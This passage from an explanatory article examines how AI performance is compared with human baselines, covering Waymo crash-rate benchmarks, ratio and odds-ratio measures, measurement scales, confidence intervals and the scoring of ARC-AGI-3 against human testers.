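The last figure is based on very few crashes. Waymo counts 55 fewer serious crashes than expected from the benchmark, a 95% reduction, so its cars had about 3 where human drivers would have had about 58. A standard calculation for rare events, which treats the benchmark as exact, gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.15 for the rate ratio. For injury crashes, of which there were more than 180, the interval is narrower, at about 0.15 to 0.21. Both intervals account only for chance variation in Waymo's crashes, not for error in the benchmark.

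#### Place and road type

Some streets are more dangerous than others. Suppose people have 6 crashes per million miles in a city centre and 2 in the suburbs, and drive 20% of their miles in the centre. Their citywide rate is 2.8. A fleet of driverless taxis that has 2.6 crashes per million miles then looks barely better than people, with a rate ratio of 0.93. But if the taxis drive 80% of their miles in the centre, people driving the same share of miles there would have had 5.2 crashes per million miles, and the rate ratio is 0.5.

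Waymo reweights its human benchmarks by location, using local crash records and where its own cars drive. It can't yet do the same for time of day, because the traffic counts are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so the comparison is unfair to whichever side does more of its driving then.

Waymo's benchmarks leave out freeways, as does *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation. The study excludes both freeway crashes and freeway miles from the human data, because Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways in the years covered. Removing only one would have distorted the human crash rate.

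#### Severity and unreported crashes

The largest adjustment is for what counts as a crash. For most of the period, US rules made operators of automated cars report any physical contact, even a scrape, while the human records include only crashes reported to police. Teoh and his co-authors began with 372 incidents involving driverless Waymo cars over about 50 million miles. That is 7.4 incidents per million miles, compared with 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers, which gives a rate ratio of 1.8.

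They then read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Only 64 incidents qualified, or 1.28 per million miles. This lowered the ratio of the fleet's rate to the human rate from nearly 2 to 0.32, with a 95% interval of 0.25 to 0.40.

Teoh and colleagues included every doubtful case, and these made up 39 of the 64. Without them, the rate ratio would be about 0.12. But police were involved in 16% of the incidents that the researchers judged not worth reporting. If the same share of Waymo's 308 excluded incidents counted as crashes, the rate ratio would rise to about 0.56. Waymo would still be ahead under this fairly harsh assumption, though by much less.

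Waymo avoids most of these judgements by focusing on injuries and airbag deployments, which people are more likely to report. Towing is a misleading sign of severity because operators collect an automated vehicle that can't resume driving by itself, however slight the damage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found 791 crashes in which a tow truck took away only the automated vehicle and 159 in which it took the other party's. When Jang counted any tow as a sign of severity, backing crashes made up about ten times as large a share of driverless crashes as of human ones, but no backing crashes qualified when only a tow of the other vehicle counted.

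People also fail to report many crashes that do qualify. A US government estimate puts the unreported share of injury crashes at 32%, so Waymo divides the police figure for these crashes by 0.68, which raises its human benchmark by nearly half. Without the correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 instead of 3.77, and the rate ratio would be 0.26 instead of 0.18. Waymo acknowledges that the national estimate may not fit its own cities. It doesn't correct its benchmarks for airbag deployments or serious injuries in this way, which probably makes human drivers look slightly better than they are.

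The human and AI crash rates must also use the same unit. Police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in the United States in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. The human rate was therefore 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A self-driving car company counts each of its own cars that crashes, so its rate should be compared with 3.3. If it were compared with 1.9, a car that drove as well as the average person would look more than 70% worse.

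#### How far the benchmarks disagree

In San Francisco, the ratio of Waymo's injury crash rate to the human rate is 0.24 in the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues and 0.10 in Waymo's own analysis. Most of the difference is in the human baseline, which is 1.27 injury crashes per million miles in the IIHS study and 6.71 in Waymo's analysis. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Most of the rest presumably comes from location, because the IIHS study averages over the whole urban area, while Waymo weights its benchmark towards the streets where its cars drive. Waymo's own injury crash rate also differs, at 0.31 in the IIHS study and 0.67 in Waymo's analysis, because the two cover different years and the IIHS study excludes minor complaints of pain.

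When the IIHS study includes crashes without injuries, Waymo's advantage in San Francisco shrinks to 35%. In Austin, its crash rate was 3% higher than the human rate, although the sample was small. The news site Streetsblog USA suggests in *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistent police reporting.

Driverless taxis often travel empty, which further complicates injury comparisons because fewer people can be hurt in a crash. In Jang's comparison, 28% of driverless crashes caused an injury, against 66% of crashes with human drivers. The share was 44% when the driverless car had someone in it, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Jang cautions that trips with passengers may also differ in route and time. Teoh and his co-authors treat the effect as a statistical bias, but accept that having fewer people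 at risk may be a real benefit if empty taxis don't add too much traffic.

Waymo publishes its own comparison, but it uses methods from peer-reviewed papers and releases the underlying data. The IIHS study is independent but also relies on Waymo's mileage figures. Its results apply only to Waymo, the only company that published enough mileage data for the calculation.

#### Which drivers to compare with

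All these benchmarks average over all drivers, including drunk, distracted and aggressive ones. Streetsblog called that bar "way too low" in a headline. Teoh and his co-authors also warn that beating the average doesn't make a driverless car safe. They consider the average driver and a driver at their best both legitimate baselines, but for different questions.

Waymo would like to compare its cars with sober drivers too, but nobody records how many miles people drive sober. If, for example, drunk drivers caused 20% of crashes and drove 2% of the miles, sober drivers' crash rate would be about 82% of the average, and the IIHS rate ratio would rise from 0.32 to 0.39. The ratio would reach 1 only if sober drivers crashed 68% less often per mile than the average driver.

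Data exist for one higher standard, drivers of the newest cars, which have better safety features. The insurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared Waymo's insurance claims over 25.3 million miles with those of this group and those of all drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than all drivers and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars. For property damage, the figures were 88% and 86%. The higher standard therefore makes little difference to the results, but it doesn't exclude drunk or inattentive drivers.

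### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists distinguish between competence, an underlying ability, and performance, how that ability shows on a particular occasion. For example, a tired driver who glances at a phone may still have the ability to drive well. The distinction goes back to the linguist Noam Chomsky in 1965, and Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between people and machines should respect it. According to *Just aware enough* (2026), Firestone argues that for a comparison to be "species-fair", evaluators need to allow for the particular constraints that limit a machine's performance.

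Test performance can overstate or understate ability. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives the examples of a student who passes by cheating and one who knows the subject but fails because of anxiety. Psychologists who study people guard against both errors, but the paper finds that researchers who study language models nearly always guard only against the first, by asking whether a good result reflects real ability.

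A model's failure can be just as misleading. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that can't answer a question in the required format but still assigns a higher probability to the right answer than to the wrong one. The survey also notes that human participants often receive instructions and practice trials, while the model starts with no examples. A ratio of AI to human scores from such a test partly measures this difference in preparation.

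The distinction between performance and competence also helps explain why human baselines disagree. The average of 60% on ARC-AGI-2 describes how people performed in a particular room at a particular rate of pay. The panel's 100% is closer to competence, since it shows what some people can do. Dividing one model's ordinary score by the panel's 100% therefore compares machine performance with something like human competence. It is fairer to compare an average with an average, or a pooled human result with several attempts by the machine. In the FrontierMath contest, the second approach would have meant giving o4-mini eight tries to match the eight teams.

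One reply is that users care about actual performance. A passenger gains nothing from a car that could have braked in time but didn't, and an employer pays for the work that people and machines actually produce. Waymo defends its choice of the average driver on similar grounds, because it wants to know how its cars change the present situation on the roads. This argument is strong when the baseline is the people the AI system would replace, working as they do now.

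The case for comparing performance rather than competence is weaker when the test conditions differ from those of use. If a model fails because of an answer format that no customer would require, its score is a poor guide even to how it would perform in use. Competence also matters to anyone who can change the conditions, such as an employer who might train the staff or rewrite the model's instructions and wants to know how much each could improve. A claim that machines have overtaken human ability needs a baseline that shows what people can do with practice, motivation and enough time.

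### Reporting standards for baselines

No single baseline suits every purpose, so readers need to know how researchers obtained the one they used. In 2025, Wei and colleagues wrote a reporting checklist to make human baselines more rigorous and transparent. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) lists it in a table of work on AI evaluation.

Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, developers who use a human baseline should state how many people took part, their qualifications and how they were recruited. They should also describe the testing conditions, such as which resources participants could use, and any differences from the AI system's test. They should justify using a human statistic that is neither the mean nor the same measure as the model's. Developers without a human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate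 or impractical.

ARC-AGI-2 would do well on most of these points, because its designers published the number of participants, their pay and the length of the sessions, though they said little about recruitment. Under the requirement to justify an unusual statistic, they would also have had to explain, next to the 100% figure, why they compared the combined successes of many people with the score of a single AI system.

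RAVE, a checklist for driverless car research, recommends reconciling the different rules for reporting crashes and using crashes per mile rather than miles per crash. In an example from RAVE that Waymo repeats, one car travels 1 million miles per crash against a human benchmark of 750,000, and another travels 500,000 against a benchmark of 250,000. Both beat their benchmarks by 250,000 miles, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile than its benchmark and the second has 50% fewer.

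## When dividing one score by another makes sense

It makes sense to say that one car crashes half as often per mile as another, because crashes and miles are counts, and zero crashes means none at all. Many scores that people divide lack these properties, so "twice as good" may mean very little for them.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens published a classification of scales that researchers still use. An ordinal scale gives only an order. Finishing places in a race, for example, show that the second-place runner beat the fourth-place runner, but not by how much. An interval scale has equal steps but an arbitrary zero. The rise from 10°C to 20°C is as large as the rise from 20°C to 30°C, yet 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because zero on the Celsius scale is only the freezing point of water. A ratio scale has equal steps and a true zero, which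 means none of the quantity being measured.

A simple way to check whether a ratio is meaningful is to change the units and see if it stays the same. The ratio of 20°C to 10°C is 2, but in Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 68 and 50, and the ratio is 1.36. On the Kelvin scale, which starts from a true zero, they are about 293 and 283, and the ratio is 1.04. Changing minutes to seconds, or dollars to cents, leaves a ratio unchanged. Ratios therefore make sense for time, cost and counts, and for rates built from them, such as reports per hour.

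Test scores are harder to classify. The number of correct answers is a count, so a person with 60 correct answers has twice as many as a person with 30, but doesn't necessarily know twice as much. If the examiner adds 20 easy questions that both people get right, the scores become 80 and 50 and the ratio falls from 2 to 1.6, although neither person's knowledge has changed.

Chess ratings, which resemble the talent levels behind the Turing Ratio, form an interval scale. Leaving draws aside, the Elo system predicts a player's odds of winning from the difference between two ratings:

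odds of winning = 10^(rating difference / 400)

Adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would change no prediction, but a player rated 2,800 would go from having twice the rating of a player rated 1,400 to having about 1.6 times as much. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, a forum essay on measuring AI progress, points out that the same results can also produce a true ratio scale, known as Bradley-Terry strength. Doubling a player's strength on that scale doubles the odds of winning against any opponent. The player rated 2,800 has about 3,200 times the strength of the player rated 1,400. A Turing Ratio calculated from contest results can therefore be a proper ratio, provided that people interpret it in terms of the odds of winning.

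### Accuracy, error and odds ratios

Percentages cause trouble because they have a limit at each end. Suppose an AI system answers 98% of questions correctly and people answer 95%.

| Ratio | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy ratio | 98 / 95 | 1.03 |
| Error ratio | 5 / 2 | 2.5 |
| Odds ratio | (98 / 2) / (95 / 5) | 2.6 |

The odds here are the number of right answers for each wrong one, which is 49 for the system and 19 for people. The odds ratio equals the accuracy ratio multiplied by the error ratio, so it is close to the error ratio when both scores are near the top of the scale and close to the accuracy ratio when both are near the bottom. For example, if the system scores 2% and people score 1%, the accuracy ratio is 2, the error ratio is 1.01 and the odds ratio is 2.02.

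All of these are correct, and which one matters depends on the use. A firm that earns a fee for each right answer would earn 3% more with the system. A firm that pays someone to correct each wrong answer would have 60% fewer corrections to pay for. The odds ratio treats the two ends of the scale alike, which helps in comparing results across tests, but it doesn't correspond to what either firm earns or spends.

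The choice between a plain ratio and an odds ratio can change which of two results looks more impressive. *A Test for Evaluating Performance in Human-Computer Systems* (2022), by Campero, Malone and colleagues, proposes a ratio as the standard measure of how much better people and computers do together than alone. The supplement to a later version, *A Test for Evaluating Performance in Human-AI Systems*, lists 79 results as plain ratios and, for most measures, also as odds ratios. In one experiment on teaching mathematics, the computer alone scored 51% and the combination of person and computer scored 60%. In another, on classifying endoscopy images, people alone detected 93% of the true cases and the combination detected 96%. From these figures, the mathematics experiment has the larger plain ratio (1.18 versus 1.03), but the endoscopy experiment has the larger odds ratio (about 1.8 versus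 1.4).

| Task | Better of the two alone | Together | Plain ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching mathematics | 51% | 60% | 1.18 | 1.44 |
| Classifying endoscopic images | 93% | 96% | 1.03 | 1.75 |

The plain ratio shows a larger gain for teaching than for endoscopy, while the odds ratio shows the reverse. Campero and colleagues see a benefit in using odds when the last few percentage points are both the hardest to gain and the most valuable, as with lives saved or accidents prevented. They add that small changes near a limit sometimes have no value. For example, nobody may care if the cost of a customised report falls from a cent to a tenth of a cent, even though that is a tenfold improvement.

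The gap between the measures can be much wider than in these examples. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described an experiment on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score ran from 0%, the weak supervisor's own performance, to 100%, the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week, and a group of AI agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work. Dividing the agents' score by the humans' gives a ratio of 4.2. Dividing the humans' remaining distance to 100% (77 points) by the agents' (3 points) gives about 26, and the odds ratio is about 108. The last two are also sensitive to rounding. If the 97% is rounded, the true value could be anywhere from 96.5% to 97.5%, which alone moves the ratio of 26 to between 22 and 31.

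### Choosing the zero

Someone with no skill can still score above zero on some tests. Guessing on a test with five options per question, for example, gives a score of about 20%. If people score 40% on such a test and an AI system scores 60%, the ratio of their scores is 1.5. But people are 20 points above the guessing level and the system is 40 points above it, so the ratio measured from that level is 2.

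The human-normalised score makes the same correction for Atari games by subtracting the score of random play from both the AI's score and the human's. Because it divides one difference by another, it is meaningful even on an interval scale, where the zero point is arbitrary. If a game's designers had given every player an extra 1,000 points at the start, the human-normalised score would be the same, but a plain ratio would move towards 1.

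The subtraction matters more in some games than in others. *The Arcade Learning Environment* includes scores for a beginner who had never played Atari 2600 games, averaged over five attempts. The table compares these scores with those of BASS, one of the paper's learning programs.

| Game | Random play | Beginner | BASS | Plain ratio | Human-normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *H.E.R.O.* | 712 | 6,087 | 6,459 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
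| *Asterix* | 288 | 620 | 860 | 1.39 | 1.72 |
| *Seaquest* | 108 | 156 | 665 | 4.3 | 11.6 |

On *Seaquest* the beginner did little better than random play, so subtracting the random score removes most of the human score but only a sixth of the program's. Whenever random play scores above zero and the human beats it, this subtraction moves the ratio further from 1, making the program's lead or deficit look larger.

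*The Arcade Learning Environment* tried dividing scores by the random score without first subtracting it. This gave huge values on *Freeway*, where random play scores almost nothing. On *Asteroids*, the best learning program did worse than random play, averaging 907 points against 1,527, but the ratio of 0.59 made this look like a modest success. Subtracting the random score instead gives −620, and the negative sign shows that the program fell short of random play.

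Random play is only one possible zero point. On *Freeway*, a program that repeated a single action for the whole game scored 21, more than the best learning program's 19.1. The learning program shows 19.1 points of skill if zero is set at random play, but none if zero is set at the best single action. Researchers who normalise scores need to choose which level counts as no skill, because the game doesn't determine it.

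### The 52-fold speed-up

Even a quantity with a true zero can give several ratios. Anthropic gives each new model the same test, which is to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while the code still passes correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic says a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

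Suppose the original code takes 52 minutes to run. The person's version then takes 13 minutes and the model's takes 1.

| Measure | Model | Person | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed relative to the original code | 52 | 4 | 13 |
| Number of times the speed doubled | 5.7 | 2 | 2.85 |
| Share of running time saved | 98% | 75% | 1.31 |

The ratio of 13 is most useful to someone who will run the code thousands of times, because the model's version completes 13 times as many runs in a day as the person's. For a single run, the person's version already saves 39 minutes, compared with 51 for the model's. Counting doublings measures progress better if each improvement multiplies the speed, as changes to code often do. For example, a programmer who finds two separate ways to double the speed gets a 4-fold gain.

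The figure of 2.85 depends on an arbitrary zero, the speed of the original code. If that code had been twice as fast and both final versions the same, the speed-ups would be 26-fold and 2-fold. The speed ratio would still be 13, but the ratio of doublings would rise from 2.85 to 4.7. The difference between the two versions would remain 3.7 doublings. Counting doublings turns a ratio scale into an interval scale, so subtracting the counts is safer than dividing them.

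None of these figures measures how much better the model is at programming. The later doublings may be much harder than the early ones, in which case 2.85 understates the gap. The person's result also depends on the time allowed, and somebody with a week would presumably get beyond 4-fold. Anthropic calls the model superhuman at this part of research. The figures support that claim when the comparison is with a person who has one working day, but they don't show that the model is "13 times as skilled".

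### The "no good y-axis" argument

Lewis makes a general case against reading sizes into AI scores. The title refers to the vertical axis of charts of AI progress, which usually show some measure of capability rising over time. The argument has five premises:

1. Claims about how much better one AI system is than another need a scale with equal steps, and claims about how many times better need a true zero as well.
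2. The people who make these claims care about a capability, such as being good at mathematics, and not about the score on a particular test.
3. A score is two steps away from that capability. It is an imperfect reading of whatever the test measures, which in turn is only related to the capability.
4. An order can survive both steps even if the links are loose, because the better scorer is probably the better mathematician. Sizes survive only if the links are almost exact.
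5. No current measure of AI has links that tight.

It follows that current measures can show that one system is more capable than another, but not by how much or how many times.

The fourth premise is easiest to see with people. Someone who scores 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who scores 4, but it would be odd to call the first person 50% better. Converting the scores to odds makes the first person 2.25 times as good, which is no more convincing. Running is an exception, because the time and the ability are nearly the same thing. A person who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional sprinter. Football is more typical, since a player who runs 10% faster isn't a 10% better footballer.

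Most of Lewis's essay defends the fifth premise by going through the measures people use for AI. Odds of winning form a ratio scale, but a model that beats another on 99.9% of coding tasks isn't necessarily 1,000 times as good at coding, because a win rate doesn't show the margin. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number for each model, has no natural zero. Epoch AI first gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7, then 150 after changing how it set the scale.

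The steps of the index also depend on an assumption. Epoch AI uses an S-shaped curve to convert test scores into capability. On a typical test, this makes the gap between 27% and 50% worth one unit and the gap between 50% and 88% worth two. Epoch AI found that a straight line with a floor and a ceiling fits the data about as well, but it would give different steps. Lewis concedes that this affects the details more than the broad picture. A more serious problem is that designers keep producing new tests aimed at current models. If the new tests separate those models more sharply than the old tests did, the index can appear to speed up even if the pace of progress hasn't changed.

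METR's time horizon is a harder case for Lewis because minutes do have a true zero. Lewis argues that minutes of human work still don't measure capability in equal steps. Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% time horizon of 293 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 719 minutes. If capability rose in proportion to the horizon, the gain from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. Lewis suggests that the time people need rises exponentially with a task's difficulty, so steady gains in ability produce exponential growth in the time horizon. Human times also depend on who does the task. METR's own engineers were about 10 times as fast as its paid testers on tasks taken from the engineers' own code.

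The comparison of the two Claude versions proves less than it seems to, because when any quantity more than doubles, the increase is larger than the previous total. A town that grows from 2,000 people to 5,000 has added more people than it ever had before, but population is still a reasonable measure of the town's size. The comparison does show that most people don't think of capability as proportional to time horizon, but it doesn't show whether they are right. Lewis allows that people's intuitions may work on a logarithmic scale, as hearing and sight roughly do.

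The argument also doesn't apply to many performance ratios. If a firm finds that it can produce 1.5 times as many acceptable reports per hour with an AI system, its claim is about reports and doesn't require a scale of capability. Lewis recommends breaking broad questions into specific ones like this and answering them in their own units, and considers economic measures such as money the least bad summary. Even on a poor scale, a ratio above 1 between two individual scores shows which is higher. The argument does apply when somebody infers "1.5 times as capable" from "1.5 times as many reports", or treats a ratio of 6 as twice the achievement of a ratio of 3.

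### The pragmatic defence

Campero and colleagues accept much of this but still divide scores. They measure performance with a ratio of means, the average result in one condition divided by the average result in another. According to *A Test for Evaluating Performance in Human-AI Systems*, the basic requirement is a ratio scale, where zero means that none of the measured quantity is present. The supplement allows exceptions. Percentages don't strictly qualify, since doubling 60% makes no sense and a student who scores zero may still know something, but Campero and colleagues find ratios of percentages useful and calculate them.

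They extend this to ordinal data, such as ratings from 1 to 5, and cite Stevens in support. In 1951 he wrote that most scales in psychology were ordinal, and that researchers strictly ought not to calculate averages from them. He still saw a "pragmatic sanction" for doing so because it often led to fruitful results. The risk is that the ratio depends on how the scale is numbered. If people rate an AI system's essays 4 out of 5 and human essays 2, the ratio is 2. Renumbering the same scale from 0 to 4 makes the ratings 3 and 1, and the ratio becomes 3.

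A ratio suits a tool that changes performance by the same factor on every task. If a tool cuts a 60-minute job to 48 minutes and a 10-minute job to 8, both jobs go 1.25 times as fast, and one ratio describes the tool's effect. If the tool instead saves 5 minutes on every job, the ratios are 1.09 and 2, and reporting the 5 minutes is simpler. Campero and colleagues modelled a worker's speed as ability divided by the task's difficulty, multiplied by the tool's effect. Taking logarithms turns this into a sum, which standard statistical methods can estimate.

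The method did produce useful findings. In the 2022 version, over half of the 79 results showed people and computers doing worse together than the better of the two alone, and the average ratio was about 1. In a survey, 49 researchers who had written such studies gave a higher median guess of 1.2. A common measure also allowed comparisons between tasks as different as detecting faked videos and labelling scratches on cars. Switching to odds ratios changed the size of the gains, but for percentages and similar scores it could not change which results were above 1, so the finding that combinations often fail to help is more reliable than any estimate of how much they help.

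*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), published in Nature Human Behaviour, replaced the ratio with a more common measure, Hedges' g, after peer review. In the journal's *Peer Review Information* (2024), one reviewer called the ratio "straightforward and elegant", another advised playing it down as a methodological contribution, and the third objected that an average doesn't capture rare but serious errors, such as a 0.1% failure rate that cripples a software system. The revision also enlarged the review to 370 results from 106 experiments.

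Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results, with a small correction for sample size. It needs no true zero, so it avoids the main objection to ratios. However, the same advantage looks larger in a group whose members are more alike. If an AI system averages 12 and people average 10, g is about 0.5 when the spread is 4 and about 2 when the spread is 1. Like ratios, g compares averages, so it doesn't deal with rare errors either. To address that objection, the researchers suggested measures that include the expected loss from each kind of error.

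### Uncertainty in a ratio

Both numbers in a ratio are usually estimates, and the ratio inherits the uncertainty of each. Suppose an AI system scores 12 with a standard error of 1, and people score 10 with a standard error of 2. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value due to chance. The ratio is 1.2. A common way to find its 95% interval is to work with logarithms, because this turns the division into a subtraction. If the two estimates are independent, then approximately

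standard error of the log ratio = √((1/12)² + (2/10)²) = 0.217

Multiplying by 1.96, the usual factor for a 95% interval, gives 0.425. The exponential of 0.425 is 1.53, so the interval runs from 1.2 / 1.53 = 0.78 to 1.2 × 1.53 = 1.83, which means the system may be well ahead of people or well behind them.

The interval should be asymmetric around the ratio, as it is here. Dividing the human score by the AI score instead gives 0.83, with an interval of 0.55 to 1.27, and these figures are the reciprocals of the original ratio and its limits. Intervals made by adding and subtracting a fixed margin would not be reciprocals of each other.

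Most of the uncertainty in the example comes from the human score. The ratio's uncertainty depends on each standard error as a share of its own score, which is 8% for the system and 20% for the people. When these shares are squared and added, the human part makes up 85% of the total. Testing the system until its score was exact would only narrow the interval to between 0.81 and 1.78. Halving the human standard error would narrow it to between 0.93 and 1.55, but that takes about four times as many people, because the standard error falls with the square root of the sample size.

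The human score is often the less precise of the two, since running a program again usually costs less than recruiting another expert. In the earlier example, ten people solved an average of 10 puzzles, with a standard error of about 1.4. The AI system solved 9, for a ratio of 0.9. Even if the AI's score were exact, the interval for the ratio would run from about 0.69 to 1.18, so ten people are too few to show whether the AI was worse than the human average. Using the same tasks for both helps, because a hard set of tasks lowers both scores and some of the error cancels out in the ratio.

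Different methods of calculating an interval for a ratio can give quite different results. In a study with GPT-3, an early language model, Campero and colleagues had programmers build web pages with and without the model's help. The ratio of average speeds was 1.17, and three methods gave an interval of about 1.04 to 1.32. When programmers and people who couldn't program both used GPT-3, the ratio of their speeds was 1.07. The method the researchers recommend gave an interval of 0.93 to 1.24, while an older one, Fieller's method, gave 0.67 to 1.50. The second interval is more than two and a half times as wide as the first, although *A Test for Evaluating Performance in Human-AI Systems* describes the results of the different methods as very similar.

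The disagreement becomes extreme when the human baseline is close to zero. Suppose the AI system still scores 12 with a standard error of 1, but people score 3 with a standard error of 2. The ratio is 4, and the log method gives an interval of about 1.1 to 15. Fieller's method gives no upper limit, which is more informative because the data are consistent with a human score of zero, and the ratio grows without bound as the human score approaches zero.

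Subtracting random play makes this more likely, because it moves the human score closer to zero. On *Seaquest* the beginner averaged only 48 points above random play over five games. If that average had been 30 points lower, BASS's human-normalised score would have been 31 instead of 11.6, and if it had been 30 points higher, 7.1. On *Boxing* the beginner scored −2, random play −1 and BASS 16, so the formula gives −17 for a program that beat both. Using the more precise scores for BASS and random play, 15.5 and −1.5, doubles this to −34. Here the raw scores are more useful than any ratio.

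## How ARC-AGI-3 scores AI systems against people

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 short video games that ARC Prize released in March 2026 to test how efficiently an AI system learns something new. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, and the player presses keys, clicks on cells or undoes a move. Nobody tells the player what the controls do or how to win. A game has at least six levels, which introduce new rules or combine old ones. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. Anyone can play the 25 public games. ARC Prize keeps the other 110 private and uses 55 of them for its official scores of commercial models. It believes AI developers had trained models, on purpose or not, on puzzles much like those in its two earlier tests, so it made the private games harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them.

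The official score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE, pronounced "ray"). It starts as a performance ratio and then goes through several adjustments.

### From actions to a score

Every key press or click that affects the game counts as one action, but reasoning, tool calls and other computation don't. In the technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize explains that an intelligent system limits its use of data, time and computing power, as well as its risk, and that the benchmark uses the number of actions as a proxy for all four. A system that blindly tries everything uses many actions, and people's actions are as easy to count as a machine's.

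ARC Prize then sets a human baseline for each level, using people who had never seen the game. The baseline is the median number of actions used by those who completed the level, or the higher of the two middle values when the number of people is even. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, this reflects typical proficient play and reduces the effect of luck. Scoring each level separately keeps long levels from dominating the score. In the public game vc33, the sixth level takes about 50 actions and the first fewer than 5, so if actions were totaled across the whole game, slight waste on the sixth level would obscure performance on the first.

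The score for a completed level is

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

and a level that the system doesn't complete scores 0. ARC Prize squares the ratio because a plain ratio would give half marks to a system that needed twice as many actions as a person, which it considers too generous. It also caps the score for a level at 115%. Without a cap, a system that found a glitch and finished a 20-action level in 2 actions would score 10,000% on that level.

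The score for a game is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number. The first level is a tutorial that a system can sometimes pass by luck, while later levels need a fuller understanding of the game. The final score is the unweighted average of all the game scores.

To limit costs, ARC Prize stops a run once the system has taken five times the human median number of actions on a level. A completed level therefore scores at least (1/5)², or 4%.

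### One game worked through

Suppose an AI system completes the first four levels of a five-level game and uses twice the human number of actions on each.

| Way of scoring | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Levels completed | 4 / 5 | 80% |
| Levels completed, by weight | (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 15 | 66.7% |
| Weighted, with a plain ratio | 66.7% × 1/2 | 33.3% |
| Official score | 66.7% × (1/2)² | 16.7% |

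Even if the system had also completed the fifth level at the same pace, its score would be only 25%. Someone who saw only the 16.7% score might think the system had failed most of the game.

Squaring can also change which of two systems scores higher. A system that completes only the first three of five levels, using as many actions as the human, scores 40% with or without the square. A system that completes all five levels with twice as many actions as the human would score higher than that with a plain ratio (50%) but lower with the official squared ratio (25%).

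momom2 objects in *momom2's shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that the square punishes performance below human level for no reason, and that together with the level weights it makes the score informative only when a system is already close to human level. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, defended the metric on Hacker News as fchollet, writing that it discounts brute force, rewards harder levels, and follows a standard robotics measure called success weighted by path length. That measure divides the shortest route by the route a robot took and does not square the result, so it is a precedent only for the division. Penalising brute force is a sensible aim, but it doesn't explain why the exponent should be two. Cubing the ratio would penalise brute force even more, and would give the system in the table 8.3%.

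The formula in ARC Prize's paper caps a level's score at 100%, but ARC Prize's documentation sets the cap at 115%. Suppose a system takes half as many actions as the human baseline on each of the first four levels of a five-level game, and 25% more than the baseline on the fifth. Its game score would be 88% under the paper's cap and 98% under the documentation's.

Under the documentation's rule, a system can make up for a weak level with strong ones. If it has the maximum score on four levels, it can use almost 20% more actions than the median person on the fifth and still get 100% for the game. ARC Prize says a total of 100% means that a system matched or beat the human median on every level of every game. That was correct when each level's score was capped at 100%, but it is not necessarily correct now.

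### What "100% solvable by humans" means

The human baselines come from sessions in San Francisco with members of the public. ARC Prize reports 458 participants, who had one attempt at each game they played and didn't know they were helping to test AI. They received about $130 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they solved. The paper instead reports 486 participants and 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. Chollet said many of the testers were unemployed or underemployed, and contrasted them with the PhD-level experts used for other AI tests.

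ARC Prize published the results for the 25 public games. People played them 342 times and completed every level in 145 of those plays, or 42%. All ten people who tried r11l solved it, but only 2 of 14 solved bp35 and 2 of 12 solved sp80. Many of those who failed got far into the game. For example, four people completed eight of bp35's nine levels.

ARC Prize claims that people can solve 100% of the games. This means that at least two people completed each game, the same standard used for ARC-AGI-2, though a typical person doesn't solve them all. ARC Prize revised or dropped any game that fewer than two people solved.

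The 42% may understate what people can do. Players had a soft limit of 20 minutes per game, and the $5 bonus rewarded skipping hard games, as it had in the ARC-AGI-2 sessions. Failed attempts that lasted less than 20 minutes had a median length of 4.7 minutes, so many people probably gave up early. ARC Prize removed sessions where participants clearly weren't trying.

The 100% human baseline also isn't the average person's score. People who get stuck on a level don't affect its baseline, but they would score 0% on it if ARC Prize scored them as it scores AI systems. Suppose five people try a level and three complete it, in 8, 12 and 20 actions. The baseline is 12 actions, so the five people would score 115%, 100%, 36%, 0% and 0%, an average of about 50%.

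OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) uses the published gameplay logs to estimate that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but the estimate is consistent with the 42% solve rate, and momom2 independently put the average at roughly 40% to 80%. A system that scores 38% therefore has a ratio of 0.38 against ARC Prize's baseline and about 0.8 against OpenAI's estimate of the average tester.

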